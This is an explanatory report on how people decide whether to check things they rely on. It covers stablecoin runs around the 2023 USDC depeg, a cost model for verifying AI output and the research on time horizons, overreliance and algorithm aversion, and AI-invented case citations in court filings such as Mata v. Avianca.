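| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Circle discloses that it has $3.3 billion there | Price begins to plunge |
| Saturday, March 11 | Circle promises to cover any shortfall | Price falls as low as 86 cents, then partly recovers |
| Sunday, March 12, 6:15 p.m. | The government protects all of the bank's depositors | Price rises sharply |
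| Monday, March 13 | Circle resumes redemptions | Price returns to $1 |

About 43 hours passed between Circle's disclosure and the government's announcement. The $3.3 billion at the bank was about 8 percent of the reserves, so the rest would have covered about 92 cents per coin even if the bank had repaid nothing. The possible loss alone doesn't explain why anyone sold for 86 cents.

One reason to sell was the fear of being last to redeem. Suppose Circle had redeemed half of the 40 billion coins at full value and then lost the whole $3.3 billion deposit. The remaining 20 billion coins would have been backed by $16.7 billion, or about 84 cents each. Sellers may also have needed cash immediately or suspected other losses.

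Circle's promise to cover the shortfall couldn't remove this fear. The Block's *USDC will remain redeemable 1 for 1 with U.S. dollar, Circle says* (2023) reported the promise on Saturday afternoon, and Du and colleagues think the promise helped support the price. But Circle had only $0.34 billion of equity at the end of 2023, about a tenth of the amount it had held at the bank. According to Fortune's *Coinbase offered 3B backstop to Circle in bid to stabilize USDC* (2023), the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had offered Circle a credit line that would have strengthened the promise, and the two companies were about to announce it when the government acted.

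Some holders had left before Circle disclosed the amount. Circle had already said that part of its $9.88 billion of cash was at the bank, but not how much (Schwartz, 2023, *Circle reveals it has $3.3 billion stuck at Silicon Valley Bank*). Redemptions peaked shortly before Friday night's announcement, and Du and colleagues suggest that those who left early may have been better informed. The announcement came just as Circle was halting most redemptions for the weekend, so it is impossible to say how much of the plunge the announcement caused.

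The trouble spread to Dai, another stablecoin, although it had no deposits at the bank. To keep Dai at a dollar, its issuer had set up an automatic exchange that swapped one USDC for one Dai. When the price of USDC fell, traders used the exchange to get rid of it, depositing around 1 billion USDC a day on Friday and Saturday, and the price of Dai fell too. A repo lender could have raised its haircut overnight, but the exchange accepted USDC at full value up to a daily limit. Dai's governing community approved a lower limit and a higher fee in just over two hours, but its rules delayed the change by 48 hours, and by then the crisis was nearly over.

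Dai had similar exchanges with two smaller stablecoins, and traders used those exchanges to swap cheap Dai for better coins. One of the two stablecoins, USDP, fell to about 91 cents. Meanwhile Tether, the largest stablecoin, rose slightly above a dollar, so traders weren't fleeing stablecoins in general.

### Does disclosure cause runs?

Moneyness (2023), a blog on monetary economics, argues that the run would probably never have happened if Circle had been as secretive as its competitors. Neither Tether nor Paxos, the issuer of USDP, disclosed where it banked, so nobody had a reason to ask questions about them. The post says both companies' coins held steady, but Du and colleagues' figures show that USDP didn't. Tether did, though possibly only because it had no money at Silicon Valley Bank.

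Zhu (2024), in *Information Structures in Stablecoin Markets*, models the decision to sell. A holder who sells gets $1. A holder who keeps the coin gets $1 plus a small return η if the issuer survives, and nothing if it fails. Selling is therefore better if the chance of failure is above

η / (1 + η)

If the return is 5 percent, a holder should sell once the chance of failure exceeds about 4.8 percent. The issuer fails if holders sell more than its reserves can cover, so each holder has to guess what the others believe.

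In this model, more precise public information makes runs less likely when reserves are strong and more likely when they are weak. Public good news reassures each holder about both the reserves and the other holders. More precise private information has the opposite effect. Zhu suggests that coins with secretive issuers may be stable partly because their holders disagree so much about them.

Ahmed, Aldasoro and Duley (2024), in *Public information and stablecoin runs*, reach a similar conclusion about public information, except that its effect depends on how good holders already think the reserves are. They tested their model on past events by estimating how far a coin's price would have strayed from $1 without each event. When doubts about Tether's reserves spread in 2018, its price strayed about nine times as far as estimated. After Dai began accepting USDC as backing in 2020, its price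 strayed between 33 and 91 percent less than estimated. But these events changed what people thought of the reserves rather than how much the issuer disclosed, so they test the claim about disclosure only indirectly.

Disclosure can also change which reserves an issuer chooses. *Runs, transparency and regulation* (2024) argues that issuers who know that holders can see the reserves should keep more of them in assets that are easy to sell. This doesn't always work, since Circle published regular reports and still left $3.3 billion in one bank. Disclosure that begins after the reserves have gone bad can also set off a run.

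### The dispute over opacity

Holmstrom defends opacity in money markets but doesn't claim it is always good for society. He made the case in a conference paper published in 2015 with replies from two discussants.

Philipp Hildebrand, a former head of the Swiss central bank, pointed to new European rules that could force a failing bank's lenders to absorb some of its losses. These lenders sometimes face the same kind of risk as shareholders, so it is rational for them to want more information, which fits Holmstrom's theory. The disagreement is over whether bank debt can still be something nobody needs to investigate.

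The economist Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden thinks Holmstrom overlooks when debt falls due. A shareholder commits money for good, while a lender expects to get back the whole loan, which at an interest rate of 5 percent is 20 times a year's interest. Von Thadden imagines a debt that pays interest forever but never has to be repaid, and a share that returns the whole investment after one period. The debt would be stable, but the share would be fragile because its holders could take out all their money every period, even though people usually rely on shares to absorb losses.

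If von Thadden is right, secrecy can't prevent every run, since equally ignorant lenders may still fear each other's withdrawals. He offers this as an addition to Holmstrom's account.

The more serious objection is that if nobody checks, risk can build up unseen in the years before a crisis, as in Gorton and Ordoñez's model. Holmstrom accepts this. He writes that everything that makes debt easier to trade in good times "pushes risk into the tail", meaning into rare disasters, and admits that he has said very little about how to deal with it. He tentatively suggests more capital, along with regular stress tests and closer monitoring of banks, so that somebody checks even if most lenders don't.

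Holmstrom would also publish less about the stress tests in bad times, when exposing one weak bank could start a panic. But lenders who knew this policy might treat the silence as bad news. Clearinghouses reduced that problem by silencing all their members at once while making a joint promise.

### Evidence for the theory's three predictions

Dang and colleagues' review covers research on three predictions of their own theory. The first is that bad news changes how much people lend more than it changes interest rates. As evidence, they cite the runs of 2007 and 2008 and a study by Pérignon, Thesmar and Vuillemey of short-term debt that European banks sold to large investors between 2008 and 2014. Some of these banks lost this funding altogether, but interest rates rose little. The banks that lost it tended to perform worse afterwards, and the market as a whole never froze. Informed lenders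 seem to have identified the weak banks without scaring other lenders out of the market.

The second prediction is that some debt becomes worth investigating in a crisis. Gallagher and colleagues tested this by counting how often people opened American money market funds' filings on a regulator's website in 2011, when investors feared that European governments would default. Views rose sharply, almost entirely for funds with mostly professional investors, which also had the largest withdrawals. Brancati and Macchiavelli found that more analysts followed banks at the start of the 2007 crisis and that their forecasts became more alike. When forecasts were more precise, insurance against a weak bank's default cost more, but only during the crisis.

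Ordinary corporate bonds show a similar pattern. Kwan found that yields on AAA bonds moved with Treasury yields and had no clear relation to the issuer's share price. Yields on the riskiest bonds moved with the share price instead. It seems that the holder of a very safe bond can ignore most news about the company.

The third prediction is that money markets work better with little disclosure. In 2013 the European Central Bank began to require data on every loan behind the securities it accepted as collateral. Balakrishnan, Ertan and Lee found that senior mortgage securities then became 7.9 percent less liquid, while riskier ones became 5 percent more liquid. Liquidity fell most where investors differed most in their ability to use the data, which is the same problem the treasurer had with the file of mortgages.

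Dang and colleagues also cite American rules, announced in 2014, that required some money market funds to let their share price vary instead of holding it at $1. More than $1 trillion left these funds, and those that remained took more risk. Dang and colleagues conclude that both reforms backfired. That conclusion is too strong for the American reform, because it also let funds charge for withdrawals or block them. This change alone could have driven investors away. Much of the money went into funds that held government debt, which some regulators might have welcomed.

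When American dealers had to start reporting their corporate bond trades, the added openness had a neutral or positive effect on bonds at the lower end of investment grade. Those bonds were already sensitive to news, so the result doesn't contradict the theory, but it does limit the case for opacity.

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their formal model leaves out differences in skill between investors and cases in which some banks lose funding while others keep it. Much of the best evidence is about those two things, so it supports the general idea better than it supports the model.

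### What each cure needed

A guarantee worked only if the guarantor could afford it. The clearinghouse's promise was limited by its members' combined assets, and Circle's by its small equity and whatever outsiders would lend it. The Federal Reserve could create dollars, and the Treasury could tax or borrow.

Credible information helped when it showed there was enough money to cover the losses. Circle's figure of $3.3 billion was accurate, but it was much more than Circle could cover alone. The American stress tests also revealed shortfalls, but the government had already agreed to fill them.

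Time helped if holders couldn't redeem or sell and the missing information was coming. BNP Paribas reopened its frozen funds after about three weeks with losses of less than 2 percent. Circle could stop most redemptions, but it couldn't stop people selling USDC to each other, so the price kept moving all weekend.

According to Zhu, the US GENIUS Act of 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to back their coins fully with safe assets and to report on their reserves every month, but it does not provide deposit insurance or support from the Federal Reserve.

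## When it pays to check an AI's work

Many people use AI unchecked, acting on its output without testing whether it is right, much like the fund manager who saw no point in paying for a study of short-term debt. A small model with invented numbers shows when such a user should start checking and when it makes more sense to stop using the system.

### Three options

Suppose an importer has an AI system work out the customs duty on each shipment. This saves her S compared with doing the work by hand. If the system makes a mistake and she doesn't catch it, she loses L. She believes the chance of a mistake is q. Checking costs her c and catches a share d of the mistakes. On average, each option is worth:

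- unchecked use: S − qL
- checked use: S − c − q(1 − d)L
- doing without AI: 0

Checking prevents an expected loss of qdL, which plays the same part here as the value of information did for debt. She should check once qdL is greater than c, so her checking threshold is

q = c/(dL)

The table shows what each option is worth in dollars per shipment if S is 300, L is 2,000 and d is 0.8. It compares a check that costs $40 with one that costs $400.

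| Believed error rate | Unchecked use | Checked use, c = 40 | Checked use, c = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 280 | 256 | −104 |
| 2.5% | 250 | 250 | −110 |
| 10% | 100 | 220 | −140 |
| 15% | 0 | 200 | −160 |
| 30% | −300 | 140 | −220 |
| 65% | −1,000 | 0 | −360 |

If a check costs $40, the importer starts checking at an error rate of 2.5 percent and stops using the system at 65 percent. Between those rates, she responds to bad news about the system by checking its work, and she keeps using it. If a check costs $400, perhaps because she would have to retrace every step of a long calculation, checking never pays. She accepts everything the system produces until she thinks it is wrong 15 percent of the time, and then she stops using it.

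As long as she believes the error rate is below 2.5 percent, she uses the system without checking it in both cases. An observer couldn't tell from this behavior alone whether bad news would make her start checking the system or stop using it.

### When users skip the checking stage

Unchecked use stops paying when q reaches S/L. A stage of scrutiny exists only if the checking threshold is lower than that, so that c/(dL) < S/L. This simplifies to

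c < dS

At an error rate of 15 percent, mistakes cost the importer $300 per shipment on average. A check would prevent 80 percent of that loss, or $240, so it has to cost less than that to be worth using. She wouldn't use a $250 check, even though it would cost less than the $300 the system saves her.

The condition doesn't depend on L. When mistakes are more harmful, users start checking at a lower error rate and also give up at a lower one, but this doesn't create a checking stage where there wasn't one.

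In the model, fixing a mistake costs nothing once she has found it. If she has to redo the shipment by hand, she loses the $300 saving on it, and a check that costs more than about $204 isn't worth using at any error rate. With the $40 check, she would start checking at an error rate of 2.9 percent and give up at about 41 percent.

She may also have somewhere else to go, as money market funds did in August 2007. If a rival AI system is worth V per shipment to the importer, she leaves when unchecked use is worth less than V, and the condition for a checking stage becomes c < d(S − V). With a rival worth $250, the limit falls to $40. Even the cheap check then gains her nothing, and she switches at an error rate of 2.5 percent without having examined a single result. (She has to believe that the rival doesn't share the fault, which is harder if many products depend on the same few models.)

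She could also limit the system to shipments where a mistake would cost less. If a mistake would cost $1,000, she can tolerate an error rate of up to 30 percent without checking. A repo lender who raises a haircut similarly keeps lending but reduces the possible loss.

### How quickly beliefs can change

The importer whose check costs $400 goes from full use to none at a single error rate, but a large group of such users would not necessarily stop using the AI together. If they differ only in what a mistake costs them, spread evenly from $1,000 to $3,000, none will have stopped at a believed error rate of 10 percent, a quarter at 12 percent, half at 15 percent and three-quarters at 20 percent. Use therefore falls slowly if the believed error rate rises slowly, but if one news story raises everyone's belief from 5 to 20 percent, three-quarters stop at once. The debt model also produced a sudden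 collapse mainly when the news came in large steps.

New evidence changes a belief more when the belief rests on less evidence. Suppose two users both think a system is wrong 2 percent of the time. One has checked 200 results and found four mistakes. The other has never checked, and gives the system's good reputation as much weight as ten results of her own. Each then sees two new results, both wrong. The first user's estimate rises to 6 in 202, or about 3 percent. The second user's rises to 2.2 in 12, or about 18 percent, which is above the rate at which the importer with the expensive check would quit.

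People who never check often find checking too burdensome, so they also have no checking stage to fall back on. This is probably the closest parallel between unchecked AI use and the unexamined land in Gorton and Ordoñez's model. But the arithmetic assumes that the two mistakes are a fair sample. Newspapers report a mistake because it is a mistake, so a sensible reader would give it less weight than one in her own work.

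### Why longer tasks can be harder to check

When an AI system answers a short question, the user often knows enough to judge the answer. A report that would have taken her several days to write is harder to judge. She would have learned the subject by writing it herself, and she may have to learn it anyway to check the AI's version properly, in which case c approaches S.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes in half of its attempts. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve relating that time to the system's chance of success (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon among public models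 at 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year.

Suppose a system saves a person the full 27 hours and a check catches 80 percent of errors. By the condition above, she will never check the work if doing so takes more than 21.6 hours. How long a check takes depends on the task. If a computer can test the result, a 27-hour job may be as quick to check as a one-hour job, and c falls relative to S as tasks grow. If the result is a judgment, someone has to follow the reasoning to check it.

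METR's work shows how much work that can take. When METR (2026) updated its measurements earlier in the year, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. The November tests included some tasks that no program could score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes one that asked AI systems to design evaluations for METR's research. METR's staff had to score the designs themselves and found none good enough to use.

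The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if the human times were off by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, so the growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves.

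Making a task ten times longer may not always make it harder by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for them than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

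A long horizon also doesn't make unchecked use safe for tasks of that length, because the system by definition fails at half of them. With the importer's numbers and a 50 percent error rate, unchecked use loses $700 per task, while use with the $40 check still gains $60. The system can be worth using on such tasks, but only for someone who can check its work cheaply.

Error rates on ordinary work also seem to rise as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's coding agents speed up its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often the agents finished a job without human help.

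| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates roughly doubled or more in seven months, but they were lower for longer jobs in both. They also ranged by type of work from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, asks how long a task can be for an agent to succeed 80 percent of the time. In Faisal's summary, the answer is about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's results were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 20 percent error rate would already be too high for the importer to use the system unchecked.

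However, these failure rates probably overstate q, which counts only mistakes that look like finished work. When an agent gets stuck and asks for help, the user loses some time but isn't misled. Rare failures that look like successes may therefore be a bigger risk to a company than frequent, obvious ones.

Better test scores don't remove the need to check. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI ability (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

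### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI system could make checking much cheaper. If it reviews each of the importer's shipments for $5 and catches 80 percent of the first system's mistakes, she should use it at almost any error rate. But the two systems may make the same mistakes, because both might have learned from the same outdated tariff table or misread the same ambiguous invoice. If the second system shares half of the first's mistakes and catches 80 percent of the rest, it catches only 40 percent overall.

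Even that check is useful to someone whose only other check costs $400. It pays once the error rate reaches about 0.6 percent, and it lets her keep using the AI until the rate reaches about 25 percent instead of 15. A $5 check creates a stage of scrutiny if it catches at least 1 mistake in 60.

A bigger danger is that she overrates the checker. If the true error rate is 30 percent and she thinks the second system catches 80 percent of mistakes, she expects to gain $175 per shipment. If it actually catches 40 percent, she loses $65 per shipment. This would be the same mistake made by investors who assumed that the defaults behind a pooled security were independent.

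The overlap should shrink if the second system has something different to work from, such as the official tariff schedule or a program that recalculates the duty. Asking the same system whether it is sure gives it no new information. When the answer is a judgment, current systems may be weak checkers. Faisal reports that in METR's tests they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

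An AI checker may be suspicious of AI work, but this helps the importer only if the checker also finds the mistake. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked language models to rate how much they trusted human experts and algorithms. They rated human experts higher, by an average of about 16 points for larger models and 21 for smaller ones. They rated a language-model agent even lower than a plain algorithm.

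### What happens when colleagues stop checking

So far each user has decided without seeing what others do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who can see what others do. At each of 100 steps, a user faces a task and can solve it alone, accept an AI's answer without checking, or verify the answer. These are the importer's three options, except that a simulated user working alone may also get the task wrong.

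Users start with a belief about how often the AI is right, partly right or wrong, and revise it as they go. They learn how good an answer was if they verify it, but accepting it unchecked gives them only a weaker signal that tends to overstate its quality. They usually choose the option that looks best, but with some randomness.

Biswas then adds social proof, which makes unchecked use more attractive to a user when more of their contacts accepted AI answers unchecked at the previous step. With a poor AI and hard tasks, social proof cut the share of users who verified from 0.292 to 0.004. Overreliance, which counts each wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly right one as a half, rose from 0.303 to 0.513 per task.

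Contact between users didn't have this effect by itself. When users only learned from each other's results, their levels of trust became more alike, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 regardless of the network's shape. When they copied each other's opinions, well-connected users had some influence. A network whose best-connected members started out sceptical ended with average trust of 0.455, compared with 0.530 where connections and initial trust were unrelated.

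### Could the change be sudden?

Biswas works out when social proof could tip a population from one state to another, using a simplified version with only two options, being careful and using the AI unchecked. Let u be the share of unchecked users, s the strength of social proof, b the advantage of being careful, and θ how reliably people pick the better option. The population is at rest when

u = F(θ(su − b))

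where F turns a score into a share between 0 and 1. A higher u makes unchecked use more attractive, which raises u again. At its strongest, this feedback turns a rise of one percentage point in u into a further rise of θs/4 points. Tipping therefore requires θs to be greater than 4, so that a change can more than reproduce itself.

The value of b must also be in the right range. If θ is 10 and s is 0.6, then θs is 6 and b has to be between about 0.26 and 0.34. With b at 0.30, the same population could settle with either 7 or 93 percent of people using the AI unchecked. A shock could push it from one state to the other, and it would stay there after the shock passed. If b were 0.20 or 0.40, the population could settle at only one level of unchecked use.

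The full simulation never behaved this way, although θs was as high as 6. As Biswas increased social proof, verification declined smoothly. Populations ended up in the same state whether they started with high or low trust, even when θ was 30, so weakening the social proof would bring verification back. Biswas attributes this smooth, reversible decline to differences between users and to the changing advantage of being careful, which keep the whole population from reaching a tipping point together. In practice, Biswas expects people to stop checking gradually, which would make the change harder to notice.

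Biswas tried three remedies in a population where social proof had reduced verification to 0.04.

| Change | Share who verify | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Make verification visible to others | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Weaken social proof by 40 percent | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Cut the cost of checking by three-quarters | 0.12 | Not given |

Making checks cheaper helped the least, whereas the importer's decision depended entirely on the cost of a check. The importer, however, had no colleagues to imitate. The comparison between remedies is also uneven, because Biswas made the influence of seeing others verify more than three times as strong as the influence of seeing them use output unchecked. When seeing others verify had a weaker influence, the recovery was only partial.

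The simulation is better evidence about how people drift into unchecked use than about a run. Its AI never gets better or worse, so no bad news arrives, and Biswas doesn't let users react to others giving up on AI. The simulation also assumes, without testing, that people imitate unchecked use. A run would need people to imitate those who leave, so that each departure makes the next more likely. The same mathematics would allow that, but ordinary differences between users might make it gradual too.

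### Do people give up on a system that errs?

The importer adjusts her estimate after a mistake and then compares costs. Some experiments suggest that real people react more strongly. In five studies published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed people forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. The participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

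Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023) cites an earlier study, by Dzindolet and colleagues in 2002, as evidence that even minor errors can make people trust a system far too little.

Other results limit the finding. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, as long as they hadn't seen the algorithm err. In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People seem to avoid algorithms when they have seen them make mistakes and can't correct them. Someone who doesn't check an AI's work sees few of its mistakes, so her trust in it could be high but untested.

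These studies used simple forecasting tools. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten examples of the tool's work, with errors in one, three or five of them. Each person then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Under the auction's rules, the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

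| Errors seen in ten examples | Average bid | Expected reward at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is 50 cents times the success rate people had seen. It falls by 44 percent between one error and five, while the bids fall by only 22 percent. People reacted less to additional errors than the calculation implies, whereas in a panic they would react more. Bids were low from the start, perhaps because people disliked the risk or doubted their own ability to write the instructions.

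Anthis and colleagues had also expected mistakes on easy diagrams to do more damage than mistakes on hard ones. Two earlier studies had found that people thought a system was less accurate after it failed at something easy. Here the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, which is not a clear difference. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more, so they may have changed opinions without much changing behaviour.

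The experiment leaves out much of what made 2007 dangerous. Participants saw the errors before they had relied on the tool, they had a summary of the error rate, and they couldn't see other people stop using it. The experiment tests how people set their initial trust. A person who has used a system unchecked for a year and then learns that it was often wrong might react quite differently.

The type of mistake seems to matter as well. *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 study of how chatbots should apologise, classed 17.5 percent of people's comments after a hallucination, in which a chatbot makes something up, as expressing a complete or future loss of trust. The figure was 9.2 percent after an ordinary factual error and zero after a biased answer.

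Most people who saw a hallucination did not give up on the chatbot. In about 20 percent of responses, people said their trust would depend on how it performed in future. In about 20 percent they accepted that AI makes mistakes, and in 15 percent they mentioned changing how they would use it. (A response could fall into more than one category.) Some of these people sound like the importer with the cheap check, who stays but becomes more careful. But the study's comments cover only what people thought and intended, so they can't show whether anyone later checked anything.

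### How many people check?

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to try CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers find and summarise the published studies on a topic. The system stops at several points so a person can approve its work. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 people (35 percent) rated their trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking as high, 22 were neutral, and 19 rated it as low.

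A person can approve a step with one click, so these checkpoints may only create the appearance of checking. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort where a mistake would do the most harm, for instance by making users open a cited source before they continue. In the importer's terms, this would catch a larger share of mistakes but raise the cost of each check.

People who expected the system to save them more time were also somewhat more willing to trust it unchecked. The decision model doesn't predict this directly, because S has no effect on the checking threshold. Saving more time makes the system more worth using, but doesn't weaken the reason to check it. Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers reflect a general enthusiasm for AI, since nobody in the study completed a full review or knew how much time the system would save. People who expect large savings may also be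 busier, which would leave them less time to check.

Experience made no clear difference. Among those who called themselves researchers, 30 percent gave a high rating, compared with 43.5 percent of the others, but the sample was so small that the gap could easily be due to chance.

For *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. Of these, 67 percent agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, and about 10 percent disagreed. Asked which kinds of output they always verify, 68 percent chose facts, 52 percent numbers, 48 percent work-related output and 37 percent creative ideas. Another 8.5 percent said they rarely verify anything.

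This order makes sense because a fact is often quick to look up and embarrassing to get wrong, while a creative idea may have no right answer to check it against.

Pyae's main result fits the decision model less well. If trust means believing that q is low, people with more trust should check less. Pyae found almost no relationship between trust and checking (a correlation of 0.01). When Pyae removed five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, in the expected direction but still too weak to distinguish from zero.

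One possible explanation is that some people check facts out of habit, whatever they think of the chatbot. Checking could also build trust, since people who check a good system see that it is usually right. This would offset the tendency of trusting people to check less. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, so it could have missed a modest link.

If many people habitually check AI output, bad news should affect them less, because they already know roughly how often the system fails. But both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may say they check more often than they do. Pyae's respondents were also mostly young, and 70 percent were students, many of them in technical subjects. They may have had more time to check than someone using AI at work, and a better idea of what to look for.

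## Invented citations in court filings

When someone uses AI to prepare a court filing, an opponent has a reason to check it, and a judge may describe any mistakes in a public order. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly cited cases that an AI system made up. The legal profession therefore learned early about this kind of AI failure and has had more than three years to react.

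### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers answered with a filing that cited several earlier decisions that supported his position. Steven Schwartz had researched and written it with help from ChatGPT, but he wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

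Judge P. Kevin Castel describes what followed in his sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts, including one from a supposed appeals court decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The excerpt first described a claim over a death, then a claim by a passenger who had missed a flight because of overbooking. The appeals court's clerk confirmed that the court had never issued the decision.

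Schwartz had made the right check. He knew of free websites for looking up cases, typed in the citation for *Varghese*, and found nothing. But the check didn't help, because he was sure that ChatGPT couldn't invent a case and assumed that this one was unpublished or hard to get.

On June 22 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had come clean when Avianca first questioned the cases. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

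Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases then added its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, in an order disciplining another lawyer.

### What the counts include

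The best-known count of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually fake citations. The table combines Charlotin's figure for May 2026 with figures from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the legal data vendor Vaquill, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

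| Date | Cases listed worldwide |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

About two-thirds of the cases listed in October were American. Vaquill counted 885 of those that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

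Charlotin finds cases through referrals, searches and automated tools, and coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. The database misses every fake citation that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but didn't write about. It can also include cases that didn't involve AI, since courts sometimes only suspect its use. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a similar problem in another tracker, which listed a Nebraska lawyer's two fictitious citations as an AI incident, although she denied using AI to write the passage and the court never established where they came from.

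The count also depends on how cases are defined. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 court cases affected by AI problems in England and Wales this year. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker, which covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases, had reached 100 by October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

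The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. But delays in adding cases may explain some of the fall. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, while the database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin must have added about 250 older cases since then, and the figures for the latest quarters will probably grow too. An increase of only 16 percent would bring the third quarter up to the current figure for the second.

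### Larger penalties and better-known offenders

The largest American penalty against lawyers in the database came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* reports that two lawyers had to pay $110,204.38, including $94,704.38 for their opponents' legal fees. Their briefs had cited 15 nonexistent cases. The judge also permanently dismissed their clients' claims, which may have cost the clients far more. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports the highest Canadian figure, $31,150 in costs.

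Most penalties are much smaller. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than $1, and the median payment is $3,000, less than in *Mata*. Some lawyers have temporarily lost the right to practise. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they tried to correct the filing.

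Large firms and judges have made the same mistake. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered the international firm K&L Gates and a second firm to pay about $31,000 over a brief with invented citations. He wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the cases. That October two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors. Both had already withdrawn the orders. In a blog post, laoujin (2026) writes that solo and small firms were responsible for 90 percent of sanctioned filings, but the figure can't be checked against Charlotin's database, which doesn't record firm size.

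### Rules that demand checking and rules that forbid use

American federal courts already had a rule that makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. After *Mata*, some judges added their own. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, considered a similar rule for itself and decided against it. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Ninth Circuit required certificates only from the one firm it had sanctioned, for two years.

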